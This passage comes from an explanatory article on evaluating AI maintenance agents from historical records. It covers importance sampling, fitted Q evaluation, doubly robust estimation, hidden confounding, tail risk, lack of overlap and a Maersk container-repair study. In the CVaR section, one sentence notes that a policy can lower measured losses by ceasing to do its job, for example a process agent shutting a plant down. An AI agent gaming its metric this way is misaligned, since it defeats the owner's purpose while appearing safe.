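| What the 200 histories contain | Probability | Estimated cost per pump |
|---|---|---|
| No pump that went eight quarters without service | 46% | $0 |
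| One or more such pumps, none of which failed | 53% | $0 |
| One such pump that failed | 1.6% | $64,000 |

These estimates average $1,000, as the proof shows they should, but none is close to that amount. More than 98% of the time, the analyst would report that the agent costs nothing.

Only one logged pump in 12,800 (256 × 50) both matches the agent's decisions and fails. An owner with that many records would expect to find one such failure, but would have a 37% chance of finding none. The owner would need records of about 38,000 pumps for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A two-year trial of the agent on 50 pumps would be about as informative as the 12,800 records.

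Real crews don't decide by lottery or write down probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate them, for instance from how often the crew deferred pumps of similar age and vibration. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that estimating these probabilities introduces bias. Small errors in them multiply over a series of decisions. If the analyst estimates the crew's deferral probability as 0.55 when it is actually 0.5, the weight of a matching history falls from 256 to 119, and the expected estimate falls by more than half.

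An owner can make the records more useful by planning how decisions will be randomized before collecting data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how to choose the logging probabilities so that later estimates are as precise as possible. In the pump example, the crew could toss a coin once per pump and use the result for all eight quarters. About 100 of the 200 pumps would then match the agent's choices throughout, instead of fewer than one on average.

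### Effective sample size

An analyst can check how much of the data an estimate really uses by calculating the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If k histories have equal weights and the rest have none, this comes to k. The 12,800 logged pumps therefore have an effective sample size of about 50. If the agent differs less from the crew, more of the data counts. The table assumes that the agent also defers by lottery, and divides 200 by the average squared weight:

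| Agent's probability of deferring each quarter | Effective pumps out of 200, two years | The same, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 146 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 4 | less than 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | less than 0.1 |

The effective sample size calculated from actual weights can be too high when the most relevant history is missing from the records. For the agent that defers with probability 0.9, a history of eight deferrals has a weight of 110, and 43% of the agent's own pumps would have such a history. If one of the 200 logged pumps has it, the effective sample size is about 4. If none has it, which happens 46% of the time, the remaining weights are more equal and the effective sample size rises to about 13.

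Even an accurate effective sample size doesn't show whether the estimate includes any failures. With an effective sample of 50 pumps and a failure rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that no failure falls among the weighted histories. The estimated cost would then be zero, although by the rule of three the data would still be consistent with a failure rate of 6%. Analysts should therefore report how many failures have substantial weight alongside the estimate, because a low estimated cost is not evidence of safety if there are none.

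### Smaller weights, at a price

Several methods reduce the influence of huge weights. Most of them replace some of the variance with bias, which is harder to notice.

*Per-step weighting* weights each quarter's cost only by the decisions made up to then. This adds no bias, because later decisions can't affect earlier costs. For the agent that always defers, the estimate of first-quarter costs uses about 100 pumps, each with a weight of 2. By the fourth quarter about 12 pumps are left, and by the eighth fewer than one. The method is therefore most precise for early costs, which matter least for parts that wear out.

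*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the example, this gives the average cost of the matching pumps. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this estimate has lower variance than dividing by n but is biased, though the bias disappears as the data grow. If only one pump matches and it happened not to fail, the estimate is still $0.

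*Clipping* caps the weights. With a cap of 20, one failed pump among the 200 would produce an estimate of $5,000 instead of $64,000. But the average estimate also falls, from $1,000 to $78, and more data won't correct this error. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) proposes a smoother way to damp large weighted values, but for a maintenance agent those values are mostly the failures. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) sensibly repeats its clipped analysis without the clipping.

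*Marginalised weights* compare how often the two policies bring a machine into a given state, regardless of the decisions that led to it. Suppose another agent services every pump in quarters 3 and 6 and defers otherwise. Only one pump in 256 matches all eight of the agent's decisions. But if a pump's condition depends only on the time since its last service, its costs in quarter 8 depend only on the service in quarter 6 and the deferrals in quarters 7 and 8. One pump in eight matches those three decisions, or 25 of the 200. The estimate is biased if the condition also depends on something else, such as wear that a service doesn't undo. The method doesn't help with the agent that never services, because few pumps reach the state that follows eight deferrals.

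#### Comparing two agents

These methods can also rank agents in the wrong order. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill built a simple game with a row of ten positions. Moving left earns one point and returns the player to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the player reaches the tenth position, where each further move right earns ten points. The records came from a policy that moved at random for 200 steps.

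The two candidates were a policy that nearly always moves left and a far better one that nearly always moves right. With 1,000 recorded histories, importance sampling gave the worse policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. The random policy had seldom reached the tenth position, so the records contained few of the better policy's rewards. Doroudi and colleagues point out that a person glancing at the data could have seen the pattern. Overhauls resemble the moves to the right because they cost money now and pay off only after a long run of consistent decisions.

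In a second game, half of the histories lasted two steps and half lasted 80. One policy did well in the short histories and was worth 1.4 points, and another did well in the long ones and was worth 39.5. The median importance sampling estimates were 0.98 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second, because multiplying 80 ratios usually gives a long history a tiny weight. Plant records also mix short and long histories, since a pump's history ends early if its owner scraps it.

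### Fitted Q evaluation

Instead of reweighting histories, an analyst can fit a model of costs. Fitted Q evaluation, which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) proposed under that name, is the standard method. Q(s, a) is the expected remaining cost if a pump in state s receives action a now and the agent makes every decision after that. The analyst works backwards:

1. For the last quarter, fit a regression that predicts the recorded cost from the state and the action.
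2. For the quarter before, take each recorded cost and add the model's prediction for the following quarter, using the action the agent would take there. Fit a regression to these sums.
3. Repeat until the first quarter, then average the predictions over the starting states, with the agent's first actions.

In symbols, each step estimates

Q_t(s, a) = E[c_t + Q_{t+1}(s_{t+1}, a′) | s_t = s, a_t = a]

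where c_t is the cost in quarter t and a′ is the agent's next action. The method needs no logging probabilities and has no exploding weights. It can also piece together evidence from different pumps, so no single pump has to match the agent for two years.

A model-based estimate requires a regression that is accurate for the states and actions the agent would produce. Suppose the 2% of failures are spread over the two years along a wear-out curve of shape 3. Only an eighth of them, or 0.25%, occur in the first four quarters. A regression that gets this figure exactly right but assumes a constant failure rate predicts 0.5% over two years, and a cost of $250 instead of $1,000. The records contain almost no pumps with eight deferrals that could expose the error. Jiang and Li note that the size of such a bias generally can't be estimated from the data, which is why they consider model-based estimates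 hard to trust.

### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, each pump contributes

V̂(s) + [π₁(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] × (C − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂ is the model's predicted cost for the action the crew took, and V̂ is its predicted cost if the agent decides. For longer histories, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards:

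V_t = V̂(s_t) + [π₁(a_t|s_t)/π₀(a_t|s_t)] × (c_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

The estimate is right on average if either the logging probabilities or the model is right. In the first example, the crew postponed 25 services and completed 75, and the true answer is $1,000. Suppose the wrong model predicts $1,000 for a postponed pump instead of $1,200, and the wrong probabilities put the chance of postponement at one half.

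| Logging probabilities | Cost model | Importance sampling | Model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Right | Wrong | $1,000 | $850 | $1,000 |
| Wrong | Right | $600 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wrong | Wrong | $600 | $850 | $925 |

A good model usually reduces the variance too, but only the part that comes from the crew's choice of actions. Jiang and Li proved that the part due to chance in the outcomes, which includes random failures, remains even with a perfect model. For the 200 pumps and the agent that always defers, with the eight deferrals treated as one decision, a perfect model alone gives $1,000. The doubly robust estimate is also $1,000 if no logged pump matches, but −$280 if one matches and survives, and $63,720 if one matches and fails.

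The analyst must also evaluate the agent on records it was not trained on. If a vendor trains the agent on the plant's archive, the owner should withhold some pumps' histories from the vendor and use only those for the estimate.

### How the estimators perform in tests

Researchers test these methods where they can run the target policy and measure its true value. Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, mostly small games, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They obtained each true value by running the policy 10,000 times.

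No method was consistently best. The best overall, a hybrid built on fitted Q evaluation, came within 10% of the top performer in only 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 24%, and it was among the best when data were scarce. Doubly robust methods did relatively worse when outcomes involved chance, as expected from the variance result. In one comparison, longer histories made estimates ten times less accurate, and a comparable increase in the difference between the two policies made them a hundred times less accurate. In the hardest environment, a driving game with very long histories, none of the model-based methods clearly beat the plain average of the old records.

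Maintenance combines most of these difficulties, and an equipment owner can't run a policy 10,000 times to choose among the methods. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of such runs aren't available in practice for tuning an estimator.

More recent tests involve larger systems. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied five of the classical methods to language-model agents that answered questions, shopped on a simulated website and carried out tasks in text-based worlds. They made weaker versions of each agent by mixing in random actions, then measured how well each method ranked the versions, using a rank correlation where 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse.

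| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 0.82 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |

The importance weights differed by factors of 10¹⁶ to 10³⁰ because an agent that writes text can phrase each action in many ways. Weighted importance sampling relied on a single history, and some of its apparent success came from rounding errors. An analyst evaluating a maintenance agent can avoid part of this problem by using the probability that the agent defers a service instead of the probability of the exact words in its work order.

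Liu and colleagues' learned simulator predicts how the environment will respond to each of the agent's actions. The result is promising, but most of the correlations come from only five versions of an agent, and one has a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 1. A correct ranking also doesn't show how much an agent will cost.

*DT²* (2026) argues that fitted Q evaluation can rank policies more reliably than it estimates their values, because biases tend to cancel in a comparison of two policies. This may hold for two versions of the same agent, but it is less likely to hold when an owner compares an agent with the current crew, because the records cover the crew's decisions well and the agent's poorly. *RoboFQE* (2026), which evaluates robots from recorded movements, similarly finds its estimates reliable for policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour, but not for those that depart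 sharply from it.

Many researchers now report results from several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four because each trades bias against variance differently. Disagreement between estimators is a useful warning, as in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), a study of decisions on medical insurance claims, where weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation ranked different policies first out of four. Agreement is weaker evidence because the estimators all use the same records and will all miss a failure that isn't in them.

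### Learning a policy from rare failures

Analysts often want to use the records to learn a policy for deciding which machines should get a treatment, as well as to evaluate a finished agent. Hatamyar and Kreif (2023), in *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, simulated this kind of learning for a single decision and an outcome that affected 2 to 6% of cases. They scored each learned policy on a scale where 100% is the best possible policy and 0% is no better than a coin toss.

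In their most complex setting with rare outcomes, these were the scores of policies that treat every case with a predicted benefit:

| Method for predicting the benefit | 500 cases | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised doubly robust learner | 57% | 68% | 76% |
| Causal forest | 55% | 67% | 73% |
| Bayesian additive regression trees | 8% | 43% | 72% |

Hatamyar and Kreif had expected the Bayesian method to do well with rare outcomes, but an owner who used it with 500 records would have got a policy little better than chance.

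They also learned simple decision trees, which a manager can read and check. Trees based on predicted benefits usually did better than trees based directly on doubly robust scores. In the simplest rare-outcome setting, with 500 cases, trees based on predicted benefits achieved 81 to 90%, compared with 51 to 60% for the others. One likely reason is that doubly robust scores are very noisy. If a quarter of cases receive the treatment, the score for a treated case that fails includes a correction of about 4, while the true benefit is a few hundredths. A tree may therefore split the data around a handful of failures.

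These conditions make estimation easier than it is in most plants. The outcome follows a single decision, the records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome, and even the smallest sample contains 10 to 30 events. The largest contains 100 to 300. Collecting 100 to 300 failures from the sturdy pumps that fail at 0.2% a year would take 50,000 to 150,000 pump-years.

### What the technician heard

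All the methods so far fail if the crew acted on something the records don't contain. Suppose 1,000 pumps look identical in the database, but 200 of them make a grinding noise. If nobody services them, 26% of the grinding pumps and 1% of the quiet ones will fail. Technicians hear the noise and service 90% of the grinding pumps, but only 40% of the quiet ones. They record the service but not the noise.

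They therefore defer 20 grinding pumps and 480 quiet ones, and about ten of these 500 fail. An analyst sees that the crew deferred half of the pumps and that 2% of those failed. But if an agent deferred all 1,000, about 52 grinding pumps and eight quiet ones would fail, which is 6% of the total. Importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator would all estimate a failure rate of 2%, however many records the analyst had.

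Voloshin and colleagues listed unrecorded confounding among the problems their benchmark left open. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) recommends first asking whether the records could determine the agent's results at all, given how people made the decisions. If not, the analyst needs an experiment or further assumptions. People who know the work can help judge how strong the confounding may be. The easiest remedy for future records is to add a field to the work order for what the technician heard, saw or smelled.

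#### Bounding the error

For existing records, sensitivity analysis shows how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence past decisions to change the conclusion. A common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. The analyst assumes that knowing the hidden factor would multiply or divide the odds of a deferral by at most Λ (lambda), where Λ = 1 means no hidden influence.

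In the example, the overall odds of deferral are even. Each of the ten deferred pumps that failed therefore stands for itself and one serviced pump that would have failed, which gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If technicians were better at spotting pumps that were about to fail, each of the ten may stand for up to Λ serviced pumps. If they were worse at it, each may stand for as few as 1/Λ. The failure rate under the agent then lies between 1% × (1 + 1/Λ) and 1% × (1 + Λ):

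| Λ | Failure rate if the agent defers every pump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.5% to 3% |
| 3 | 1.3% to 4% |
| 5 | 1.2% to 6% |
| 9 | 1.1% to 10% |

Suppose a service costs $2,000, a failure costs $50,000 and serviced pumps don't fail. Deferring every pump then saves money if fewer than 4% fail, so the case for the agent holds only if Λ is below 3. In this example, the noise changes the odds of a deferral from 1:1 to 1:9, so Λ is 9. The range then includes the true failure rate of 6%.

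The analyst doesn't know Λ and has to argue for a value. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that decision-makers usually choose it based on their beliefs about the hidden influence, and suggests calibrating it against bounds from another method where those exist. For example, if some technicians defer more than others and the rota assigns them to pumps more or less at random, comparing their pumps gives separate evidence on the effect of deferral. The analyst can also check how much a recorded sign, such as high vibration, changes the crew's odds of deferring, and consider whether an unrecorded one, such as a grinding noise, would change them less.

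The range soon becomes too wide to be useful over a series of decisions. With eight deferrals in a row and a Λ of only 2 at each, a matching history that ended in failure could represent up to 3⁸ = 6,561 pumps instead of 256. An estimated failure rate of 2% would then be compatible with a true rate of about 50%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation when the range is wide, unless new data can resolve the confounding.

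### Estimating the worst losses

Two agents can have the same average cost but very different risks. Suppose one costs $100,000 in each of 100 plant-years, while the second costs $50,000 in 99 of them and $5.05 million in the other year. Both average $100,000 per plant-year.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases, distinguishes the two agents. For the worst 10% of cases, it is $100,000 for the steady agent and $550,000 for the other. For the worst 1%, the other agent's CVaR rises to $5.05 million. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses the worst 10% of test runs and recommends looking at performance as well, because a policy can reduce its losses by ceasing to do its job, as a process agent would if it shut the plant down.

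To estimate CVaR from a crew's records, the analyst first estimates the whole distribution of the agent's costs. The importance sampling version is

F̂(c) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × [1 if Cᵢ ≤ c, otherwise 0]

which is the estimated probability that a history costs c or less. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) explains that this "probability" can exceed 1 or never reach it. With the 200 pumps and the agent that always defers, it is zero at every cost if no pump matches, and one matching pump brings it to 256/200, or 1.28. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) keeps it between 0 and 1 by dividing by the sum of the weights.

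Dividing does not correct for failures missing from the records. The true CVaR for the worst 10% of those pumps is $10,000, because a fifth of that group fail, at a cost of $50,000 each. If the matching histories include no failures, the estimated CVaR is $0, and so is the estimated average. A tail estimate also uses even less of the data. An effective sample of 50 pumps has only five in its worst 10% and half a pump in its worst 1%.

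*Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) extends fitted Q evaluation to predict the whole distribution of costs. It warns that estimates based on importance sampling can have errors that grow exponentially. Kuang, Wang and colleagues report in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) that their method can estimate the full distribution with no more data than conventional methods need for the average. For rare failures, however, even estimating the average takes more data than most plants have.

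Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate beyond the recorded losses. The analyst picks a high threshold u and fits a curve to the losses above it. The probability that such a loss exceeds u by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail fades. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used this approach to train policies for hedging financial risks. In extreme market scenarios, these policies lost less than ones trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate.

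The extrapolation is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 50 of 1,000 histories cost more than $20,000, and σ is $10,000. The estimated chance of a loss above $100,000 is one in 7,100 if ξ is 0.1, one in 1,200 if it is 0.3, and one in 500 if it is 0.5. Fifty losses are too few to distinguish these values reliably.

The method also assumes that the largest losses follow the same pattern as other large losses. This may be roughly true in finance, because a crash is a bigger version of an ordinary fall in prices. In a plant, the worst loss often has a different cause, so the repair bills for a hundred leaking seals are little help in estimating the cost of an explosion.

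## Decisions that the records never contain

The crews in the earlier examples deferred services by lottery, so their records held at least a few cases of most decisions. Real crews mostly follow rules. Suppose a plant replaces every bearing whose vibration reaches 7 mm/s, and an agent proposes to wait until 9. The records contain no bearing left running at 8 mm/s, and ten more years under the same rule would not add one.

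Overlap is the requirement that the crew sometimes did whatever the agent would do. It holds if, in every state s that a machine can reach under the agent,

π₀(a|s) > 0 for every action a with π₁(a|s) > 0

where π₀ is the crew's probability of taking the action and π₁ the agent's. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, explain that without it the weights in importance sampling become infinite, and a fitted cost model has to predict outcomes where it has no data. An analyst may not notice. No record ever receives the infinite weight, because the crew never took the action, so the calculation leaves out the cost of those decisions and returns a figure that is too low.

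*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which overlap fails. In a structural violation, the crew never takes the action in that state, so even infinitely many records would not determine the result. In a practical violation, the crew takes it so rarely that the records contain few comparable cases. The bearing rule creates a structural violation, while the lottery creates a practical one because the crew had a one in 256 chance of deferring eight services in a row.

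Strict rules leave the least overlap, even though they are normally a sign of a well-run plant. Koo and colleagues note that recording more about each case helps control for the reasons behind a decision but makes overlap less likely. If technicians start recording which pumps make a grinding noise, and they service every one that does, the analyst knows why they acted but has no unserviced grinding pump for comparison.

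Process agents have the same problem with combinations of settings. If operators always raise the cooling flow along with the load, the records contain plenty of low flows and plenty of high loads, but never a low flow at high load. An agent that proposes this combination goes beyond the records, even though they contain each setting separately.

The analyst can check overlap, but not the assumption that the records contain every reason for a decision. Checking overlap means fitting a model that predicts the crew's action from the recorded state and looking at the predicted probabilities. If most are close to 0 or 1, the crew was following a rule.

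### Learning from a single rule

In *Offline Learning of Maintenance Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Historical Maintenance Data*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a replacement policy from simulated records with and without overlap. The simulated machine wears in random steps that average 1 unit per unit of time, and it fails when wear exceeds 15. A crew inspects it every 2.5 units of time and either leaves it alone or replaces it. An inspection costs 2, a preventive replacement 50, a replacement after failure 100, and each unit of downtime 75. Because they knew how the machine wore, they could calculate the best rule, which is to replace it once an inspection finds wear of about 10.8 or more.

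The learning program didn't know how the machine wore. It had only 100 records, each with the wear at an inspection, the action, the wear at the next inspection and the cost. From records of a crew that chose at random between waiting and replacing whenever the machine still worked, the program learned a threshold of 10.1. From the combined records of four crews with fixed thresholds of 8, 9, 13 and 14, it learned 10.3. Each of the four always followed its own rule, but for any wear between 8 and 14 some waited while others replaced.

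The third set came from a single crew that always replaced the machine at 5, so the program had no examples from which to estimate the value of waiting above 5. Tran and colleagues added 25 synthetic records. For each, they took a machine the crew had replaced, pretended the crew had left it alone, and added an increase in wear drawn at random from the real records. As a precaution, they also made the program treat waiting as somewhat costlier in the synthetic records. With these additions, the program learned a threshold of 8.

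| Policy | Replacement threshold | Average cost per unit of time | Excess over the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | 10.8 | 5.08 | – |
| Learned from four mixed rules | 10.3 | 5.16 | 1.6% |
| Learned from random decisions | 10.1 | 5.18 | 2.0% |
| Learned from the single rule, with synthetic records | 8 | 5.79 | 14% |
| The single rule itself | 5 | 7.92 | 56% |

The 25 synthetic records removed three-quarters of the avoidable cost, but they reused increases in wear only from machines that had started the interval below 5, either new or lightly worn. Using them therefore assumes that wear continues above 5 as it did below. This is true in the simulation by design, because the size of each step doesn't depend on how worn the machine already is.

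Many real parts wear faster as damage grows. A simulated machine left alone with damage just under 8 has a 1.6% chance of failing before the next inspection. If wear ran twice as fast above 8, that chance would be 17%. A crew that replaces machines at 5 would see few go past 8, and only for the last part of an interval, so its records would contain little evidence of the faster wear. The extra cost on synthetic records offers some protection, but the crew's records can't show how large that cost should be.

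### Maersk's refrigerated containers

Large archives can also have very little overlap. Nordland studied repair decisions at the shipping company Maersk, which owns about 300,000 refrigerated containers. When a container is damaged, a repair shop sends a work order with a price. If the price is above a certain limit, a regional equipment manager must approve the repair, following guidelines that set cost limits by age and region. If the manager rejects the repair, Maersk usually sells or scraps the container.

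The study covers 17,883 containers built in 2000 and 2001 that were still in use after five years. Nordland followed them for another 11.5 years, during which they had 71,668 costly work orders. The analysis leaves out 179 containers that had none. The system recorded that an order had been deleted, but not whether a manager had rejected it or the shop had withdrawn it for technical reasons, so the researchers had to sort through the managers' comments to find out what they had decided.

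A model of the managers' decisions showed approval probabilities heaped near 0 and 1. Managers nearly always approved repairs below the limits and rejected those above them. Nordland therefore restricted the new policy to what the study calls realistic actions. *Policy Learning with the polle package* (2022), which describes the software, defines these as the actions that the old policy took with a probability above some level α:

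A_α(s) = {a : π₀(a|s) > α}

The new policy picks the better action in this set. When the set contains only one action, the policy takes it, which is almost certainly what the managers would have done. At α = 1%, the set contained more than one action in only 22,313 of the 71,668 work orders (31%).

#### What counted as a gain

Minimising repair costs alone would have led to a policy of rejecting every repair. Nordland instead measured the profit from each container over the 11.5 years:

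- A fixed sum for each trip with cargo, which depended on whether the refrigeration was running.
- Minus the cost of maintenance and repairs.
- Plus the sale price if Maersk sold the container, or, if it was still in service at the end, a premium equal to the sale price of a container in working condition.
- Minus the cost of a replacement, charged at the sale or at the end of the study.

All amounts were discounted for inflation, so early income counted for more.

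The premium can decide whether a repair looks worthwhile. The study's accompanying simulation uses round figures of $700 a trip and $4,000 for the premium. Suppose an old container needs a $3,000 repair and would then make five more trips before the study ends. Approving the repair is worth 3,500 + 4,000 − 3,000 = $4,500, while selling the damaged container might bring $1,500. But if wear means the repaired container would really sell for $500 at the end, approval is worth only $1,000 and the manager should have rejected the repair.

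This matters because the new policy differs from the managers mainly by repairing more. It would have approved 4,786 work orders that they rejected, and rejected 1,150 that they approved. A premium that is too generous to worn containers would therefore inflate the estimated gain. The measure also charges for a replacement container but doesn't count the trips that the replacement makes, which would inflate the gain too. Stakeholders also suggested a penalty for cargo lost when refrigeration fails. The measure has none, although a policy that keeps more old containers in service could well lose more cargo.

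#### The estimate and its use

The estimated gain was $287 per container over the 11.5 years, with a standard error of $26. For 300,000 containers, this comes to $86 million, or about $7.5 million a year. Raising α to 2% or 3% lowered the gain only slightly, to $272. When Nordland removed the restriction and relied on the cost model alone, the estimate rose to $505, which the study treats as optimistic.

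The standard error covers chance variation but not mistakes in the assumptions. The estimates from the cost model and from importance sampling disagreed noticeably, which suggests that at least one of the models was wrong. Managers made their decisions from a central system that the researchers could also read, so the records are unusually complete. But work orders include photographs of the damage, which aren't among the variables that Nordland lists. Managers also departed from the guidelines when local demand for containers was high, and the study assumes that such departures are unrelated to later profit. If a container repaired during a shortage makes more trips because of the shortage, the analysis will attribute the extra trips to the repair.

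Multiplying by 300,000 also assumes that containers of every age and model would benefit as much as those built in 2000 and 2001.

Nordland recommended the policy as the candidate for future implementation but doesn't report that Maersk ever used it. The $7.5 million a year is therefore an estimate based on past decisions, and it hasn't been tested in a trial.

### Restricting the claim

The simulation shows why a restriction is useful. With a crude cost model and no restriction, the doubly robust estimate overstated the learned policy's value by an average of $14,472 per container, when the true value was about $1,000. A limit of 1% reduced the error to $140. Setting the limit too high has a cost as well. The best method earned $1,354 per container with a limit of 1%, and $1,298 with a limit of 10%. (The managers' own policy earned $729.)

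Instead of restricting the actions, an analyst can report results only for machines on which the crew's decisions varied. Koo and colleagues mention that people sometimes call this "moving the goalposts". The owner wanted to know how the agent would affect the whole fleet, but restricting the actions or the machines gives an answer about a modified agent or part of the fleet. A vendor should therefore say how many decisions the restriction removed. "The agent saves $287 per container" would be misleading unless the vendor added that old guidelines still settle more than two-thirds of the decisions.

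Restricting a policy to the recorded actions also rules out the largest improvements wherever a crew has consistently followed one bad rule. In the simulation by Tran and colleagues, such a policy would have kept replacing machines at 5, which costs 56% more than the best rule.

### Bounding the answer

An owner who wants to evaluate the unrestricted agent can accept a range instead of a single figure. Khan and colleagues split the value of the agent's policy into the part from decisions that the crew sometimes made, which an analyst can calculate with the usual estimators, and the part from decisions that the crew never made, which the analyst can only bound.

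The simplest bounds use the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Suppose the agent would leave bearings vibrating at 7 to 9 mm/s in service until the next quarterly check. Between 0% and 100% of them could fail before then. If these bearings make up 10% of the fleet, the bounds on the fleet's failure rate are 10 percentage points apart, which is too wide to be useful for most decisions.

Assuming that risk changes gradually gives tighter bounds. If μ(x) is the failure probability at vibration x, the assumption is

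|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L × |x₁ − x₂|

where L is the most that the probability can change per mm/s. Say that 2% of bearings just below 7 mm/s fail within a quarter, and that the bearings in question are spread evenly between 7 and 9:

| L, in percentage points per mm/s | Share of these bearings that fail within a quarter |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0% to 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% to 12% |
| 3 | 0.3% to 5% |
| 1 | 1% to 3% |

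If the analyst also assumes that more vibration never makes a bearing less likely to fail, the lower limit becomes 2% in every row. If waiting is worthwhile whenever fewer than 4% of bearings fail, the case for the agent holds as long as L is below 2.

Koo and colleagues extend this approach to treatments with several continuous components, which are closer to what a process agent controls. In their simulations, ordinary confidence intervals that assumed overlap missed the true value too often, while the bounds did not. In their reanalysis of data on pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among women in California, the ordinary analysis and the bounds led to different conclusions about one poorly supported change in exposure.

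These bounds depend on L, which the records can't supply. Data from below 7 mm/s show how fast risk rises in that range, but the plant may have chosen 7 because someone once saw bearings deteriorate quickly above it. If so, risk rises most steeply just where the records stop, and an L estimated from the lower readings will be too low. It is more honest to report the value of L at which the conclusion changes, here 2 points per mm/s, and ask engineers whether they think the true value is lower.

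### Extrapolating from physics

Engineers often know things about how a part fails that aren't in the maintenance records. If a pipe corrodes at a steady 0.2 mm a year, an analyst can work out when it will leak, even if crews have always replaced such pipes with 2 mm to spare. Khan and colleagues accept that a model can justify this kind of prediction if it has the right form, but they call the assumption that it does strong and unverifiable, because no data exist where the prediction applies.

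The synthetic wear records were an extrapolation of this kind, based on a physical theory of steady wear. The designers of the Super Puma gearbox also relied on a physical argument when they assumed that a bearing surface would flake well before a gear could break. US Navy engineers were more cautious when they dropped some submarine maintenance tasks for components that hadn't become less reliable with age. According to Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, they called the result a cost "avoidance" because they could not project failure probabilities beyond the ages they had studied. The components might still start to wear out later.

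Technicians can test such a theory on parts that crews have removed. A plant that replaces bearings at 7 mm/s has a steady supply of bearings worn to the point where its records stop. Technicians can mount these on a test rig, run them to 9 mm/s or to failure, and record how long it takes. This puts no production at risk. But a rig has clean oil and a constant load, and a bearing that lasts three months there may last three weeks in a pump that handles sand.

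### Comparing machines on either side of a limit

A strict vibration limit for replacing bearings allows one useful comparison. A bearing at 6.9 mm/s is hardly different from one at 7.1, yet the crew leaves the first alone and replaces the second. Any clear difference in what happens afterwards is probably due to the replacement. Social scientists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

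Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-Generating Policies*, turn it into a method of off-policy evaluation. For each state x they average the old policy's probability of an action over a small neighbourhood, and let the neighbourhood shrink:

p(a|x) = limit, as δ → 0, of the average of π₀(a|x′) over all x′ within δ of x

For the bearing rule, the value for "replace" is 0 below the limit, 1 above it, and ½ exactly at 7 mm/s. Wherever it lies strictly between 0 and 1, both actions occur nearby and the analyst can compare them. If β is the difference in outcome between the two actions, then

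result under the agent = result under the crew + β × share of machines whose treatment changes

Suppose 1% of all bearings fail each quarter under the crew's decisions. Near the limit, 2% of the bearings left alone fail, compared with 0.5% of those replaced, so β is 1.5 percentage points. If the agent would leave another 10% of all bearings running, the predicted failure rate is 1.15%.

This calculation requires β to be the same at every level of vibration, which is hard to believe for bearings because waiting is surely riskier at 9 mm/s than at 7. Without that assumption, as Narita and colleagues acknowledge, a comparison under a strict rule is valid only at the limit itself, so it can support raising the limit from 7 to 7.2 mm/s, but not to 9.

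The method also needs many machines close to the limit. To detect a difference between 0.5% and 2%, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, an analyst needs nearly 700 bearings on each side. Narita and colleagues applied the method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace, where customers are far more numerous than bearings and respond much sooner. They predicted that offering coupons to more people would raise revenue by more than it cost.

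Technicians can also bias the comparison. If they take a second reading whenever a pump they consider healthy shows 7.1, and record the lower of the two, the bearings just below the limit will be healthier than those just above it.

Plants often have different limits, and a rule may change over the years. Pooling such records can create overlap, as it did when Tran and colleagues combined four rules. Their simulated machines were identical, but a real plant may use a limit of 9 because its pumps are sturdier or because a failure there does little harm. In that case, its results don't carry over to a plant that uses 7.

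### Varying the timing on purpose

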